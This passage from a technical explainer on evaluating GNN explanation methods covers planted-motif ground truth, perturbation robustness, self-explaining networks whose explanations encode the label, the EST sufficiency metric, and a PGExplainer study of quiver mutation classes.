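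Some methods fail this check by design. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients differ only in sign. Saliency drops the sign, so it returns the same ranking for both classes when applied to the probability. PGExplainer's scorer for graph classification does not receive a class as input, so comparing classes requires training a second scorer with the other class as its target. With more than two classes, some overlap is normal, since an edge can raise several logits. Scoring the margin instead of the logit makes the comparison clearer.

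### When the planted motif is the wrong answer

A planted motif determines how the researchers labelled a graph, but not necessarily how the GNN predicts that label. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber and colleagues (2021) object to treating the motif as the correct explanation. Several patterns in a graph may each be enough to predict the label, and the GNN may have learned only one of them. An explanation method may also find the motif without examining the GNN, or the GNN may be too inaccurate to have learned the motif.

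In BA-2Motifs, a GNN only needs to detect the triangle at the top of a house, which contains three of the house's six edges, to tell the house from a five-node ring. Suppose a GNN does this, and an explainer correctly ranks those three edges first and orders the rest at random. Its AUC averages 0.75 when all six house edges are treated as the correct explanation. Another explainer that always highlights the whole house gets a perfect 1, even though it is wrong about what this GNN used.

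Inaccurate GNNs add to the problem. In Nerini and colleagues' benchmark, the GCN classified only 81% of the nodes in BA-Shapes correctly, whereas Ying and colleagues required at least 95% before they tested GNNExplainer. Nerini and colleagues don't use the planted motif at all, because they argue that an explanation should match the model's behaviour rather than an outside standard.

Controlled tests still need known answers, because other measures can be misleading. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations before and after changes to a graph. On one dataset, random changes lowered the cosine similarity between the two explanations to 0.80, but the overlap with the known answer fell by only 0.04. Deliberately chosen changes left the similarity at 0.92 but reduced the overlap by 0.18. Judged by similarity alone, the random changes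 would have seemed more damaging.

Li and colleagues used a synthetic graph generator meant to avoid the three problems raised by Faber and colleagues. They found that PGExplainer recovered the motif about equally well whether or not the GNN had classified a node correctly. The GNN's errors may therefore matter less than Faber and colleagues expected. Another possibility is that PGExplainer finds the motif whether or not the GNN used it, a problem that comparing explanations with the motif can't detect.

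A planted motif is best used to check the GNN before checking the explainer. One can replace a house with a ring and see whether the prediction changes, then replace only the house's triangle, and then change edges outside the motif. If only changes to the triangle affect the prediction, explanations should be judged against the triangle. A task that requires the GNN to use all of the evidence is even better. For example, in the colour-counting task used to test GraphMask, the GNN had to count every edge of both colours and made no errors. Faber and colleagues' code also includes three test tasks, called infection, community and saturation.

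### Small changes to the graph

Explanations can be more fragile than predictions. Li and colleagues found that a few well-chosen changes to a graph's edges could substantially alter the explanation, whereas random changes had little effect. The well-chosen changes almost never changed the predicted label, but they did move the probability of the predicted class by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so some change in the explanation may have been justified.

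A user can randomly add or delete a few edges outside the explanation and check whether the top K edges stay the same. An explanation that passes this test tolerates ordinary errors in the data, but it can still change if someone alters the graph deliberately. This matters when the person who supplies the graph has a stake in the explanation.

### Explanations that encode the answer

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing the prediction from the explanation, as self-explaining GNNs do, is not enough to remove these doubts. In the paper's example, each graph contains red and blue nodes and belongs to the positive class if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, neither connected to any other node.

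The extractor, which selects the explanation, can count the red and blue nodes and select the violet node if there are more blue ones, or the green node otherwise. This selection already determines the class, so the classifier, which makes its prediction from the selected node, only has to learn that violet means positive and green means negative. The network is always right, but its explanation is a node that appears in every graph and has nothing to do with the class.

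Azzolin and colleagues prove that five existing types of self-explaining GNN can reach the lowest possible expected loss with explanations of this kind. They assume that the extractor makes hard selections and that every graph contains one such irrelevant node for each class. They show that these solutions exist, but not that ordinary training will find them.

Azzolin and colleagues created explanations that were certain to be wrong by training three types of self-explaining GNN to highlight irrelevant nodes that they had chosen for each class. They used four datasets: the coloured graphs, handwritten digits (MNISTsp), molecules (MUTAG) and sentences (SST2P). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the explanations matched the chosen nodes with an F1 of at least 92%. Accuracy was never more than two percentage points below that of normal training.

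A good faithfulness metric should reject these explanations. For metrics of sufficiency, Azzolin and colleagues counted an explanation as rejected if any of up to 50 permitted changes to the graph altered the prediction. For metrics of necessity, such as Fid+, they reversed the condition. The table gives the share of explanations rejected, as a range over the three GNN types. EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is their own metric.

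| Dataset | Fid- | Fid+ | Robust Fid- | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | 12–32% | 15–27% | 0–11% | 48–49% |
| MNISTsp | 65–93% | 38–58% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 21–70% | 4–5% | 70–75% | 94–97% |
| SST2P | 8–51% | 9–44% | 4–14% | 49–62% |

The coloured graphs show why the older metrics fail. Robust Fid- removes edges, but the class depends on the numbers of red and blue nodes, which removing edges doesn't change. Fid- keeps only the explanation. If the explanation is the green node, no red or blue nodes are left, so the extractor treats the count as a tie and selects green again. The prediction therefore stays the same, and the explanation looks perfectly sufficient.

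EST tries many graphs between the explanation R and the whole graph G, and records the largest change in the prediction:

EST(R, G) = max d(prediction for G, prediction for G′), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G,

where d is a measure of distance. If R is only the green node, adding a few blue nodes but no red ones is enough to change the class. This is the first condition for a prime implicant explanation, introduced in the section on choosing K, but tested on a sample of graphs instead of all of them.

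EST was the most reliable metric overall, though not in every case. When limited to 50 changes, it still accepted about half of the wrong explanations for the coloured graphs. With more changes, it rejected up to about 65% of them, while other metrics levelled off at about 17% or did not improve. EST can also reject a good explanation if an intermediate graph is so unlike the training data that this alone changes the prediction.

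EST can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation that also contains everything the GNN needs. One network, trained normally on SST2P, returned entire graphs as explanations, and EST rejected none of them. A low rejection rate is therefore informative only if the explanations are small.

Wrong explanations also appeared without deliberate manipulation. Azzolin and colleagues trained the same types of network in the usual way, with settings that favoured small explanations. One network classified 87% of the digits correctly but highlighted the background, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another highlighted the digits, and EST rejected 2.4% of its explanations.

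Penalizing large explanations may be partly responsible. Tai and colleagues increased this penalty in a self-explaining GNN on BA-2Motifs, then ran the network again on its own explanations. With a strong penalty, even the motif edges' scores became sensitive to changes in surrounding edges, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

### What carries over to post-hoc explainers

A post-hoc explainer can't create the same code, because the GNN no longer changes after training. A GNN that counts red and blue nodes would not learn to associate violet and green with the classes, even if the explainer highlighted a violet node for one class and a green node for the other. But as with the hindsight bias described earlier, the explainer can still select a fragment for which the GNN happens to give the same answer for a different reason. Azzolin and colleagues did not test post-hoc explainers,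 so how often this happens is unknown.

To adapt their test, one keeps the selected edges, adds back random subsets of the others, and runs the GNN on each resulting graph. The toy network's +1 edge has a perfect Fid- of 0, but the predicted class changes on two of the eight possible graphs.

More samples are needed when few of the intermediate graphs change the predicted class. If 1% of them do, 50 random samples miss all of them 61% of the time, and 300 samples miss them 5% of the time. Finding even one proves that the selected edges do not guarantee the prediction. If the sample contains none, the explanation is more credible but still unproven.

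An explanation can look right and still be incomplete. Azzolin and colleagues trained self-explaining GNNs whose explanations closely matched what people expected, although the networks also relied on attributes that the explanations left out. A post-hoc explanation that matches a chemist's expectations may likewise be worth investigating further, but the match doesn't show what the GNN used.

### From edge scores to a mathematical theorem

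In mathematics, an explanation can be useful even if it is not entirely faithful, because a proof can settle whether the idea it suggests is true. He, Jenne and colleagues (2025), in *Machines and Mathematical Mutations*, used PGExplainer to study quivers, which are networks of arrows with no loops and no pairs of opposite arrows. A quiver can change through an operation called mutation. Mutation at node j has three steps:

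- for every path i → j → k, add an arrow i → k;
- reverse every arrow that starts or ends at j;
- cancel any pairs of opposite arrows.

Mutating the path i → j → k at j, for example, gives the cycle i → k → j → i. Two quivers belong to the same mutation class if a series of mutations turns one into the other. Finding such a series is hard in general, so mathematicians look for features they can use to identify a quiver's class directly.

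He and colleagues trained a four-layer GIN on quivers with 6 to 10 nodes, each labelled with one of six types. It correctly classified 99.2% of the test quivers, which had 11 nodes. They then trained PGExplainer on 1,000 quivers and began with type D, whose basic form is a path with a fork at one end. Mathematicians already knew that every quiver of type D contains one of four characteristic blocks. In He and colleagues' examples of each kind, the edges that PGExplainer scored highest tended to match the block.

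This match was weak evidence on its own because He and colleagues knew what to look for, and they tested it in two further ways. First, a linear classifier could tell the four kinds apart with 99.7% accuracy from the GNN's hidden representations, even though the training labels did not distinguish them. Second, they deleted the high-scoring edges from 32,066 quivers of type D. A type D quiver without its characteristic block should look like type A. After the deletion, the GNN predicted type A for 46.5% of the quivers, type E for 44.4%, and still type D for 8.0%.

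He and colleagues suggest that the scores were inexact, or that many of the pruned quivers were unlike the training data. The high-scoring edges clearly affected the prediction, but the results do not include a random baseline. Deleting the same number of random edges might also have changed many predictions, so it is unclear how much better the scores are than random selection at finding the edges that matter.

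The scores also highlighted edges at the opposite end of the quiver from the type D block. A comparison with the known blocks would have counted this as an error, but it was a clue to what the GNN had learned. Quivers of the related type D̃ can have a type D block at each end, so the GNN needs information from both ends to tell the two types apart.

For type D̃, the main clue came from the GNN's hidden representations. Many of these quivers consist of two type D blocks joined together. When He and colleagues looked at the rest, they found that the third-layer representations formed two clusters. Examples from each showed that quivers in one cluster had a single central cycle and those in the other had two. The researchers used PGExplainer's scores to colour the edges in these examples, but found the two families through the clustering.

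He and colleagues turned these observations into a complete list of the forms that type D̃ quivers can take, and proved it correct. A proof of this kind for type D shows that every quiver on the list can mutate into the basic form, and that mutating a quiver on the list always gives another quiver on the list. Such a result holds for quivers of every size, which examples alone could not establish. After circulating their paper, He and colleagues learned that Henrich had already proved the result in 2011 in different terms.

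The proof is about the quivers and doesn't show how the GNN classifies them. The GNN's accuracy fell from 99.6% on quivers with 12 nodes to 89.1% on those with 20, probably because four layers are too few to recognise long cycles. The theorem covers cycles of any length, so the GNN can't be applying the whole rule.
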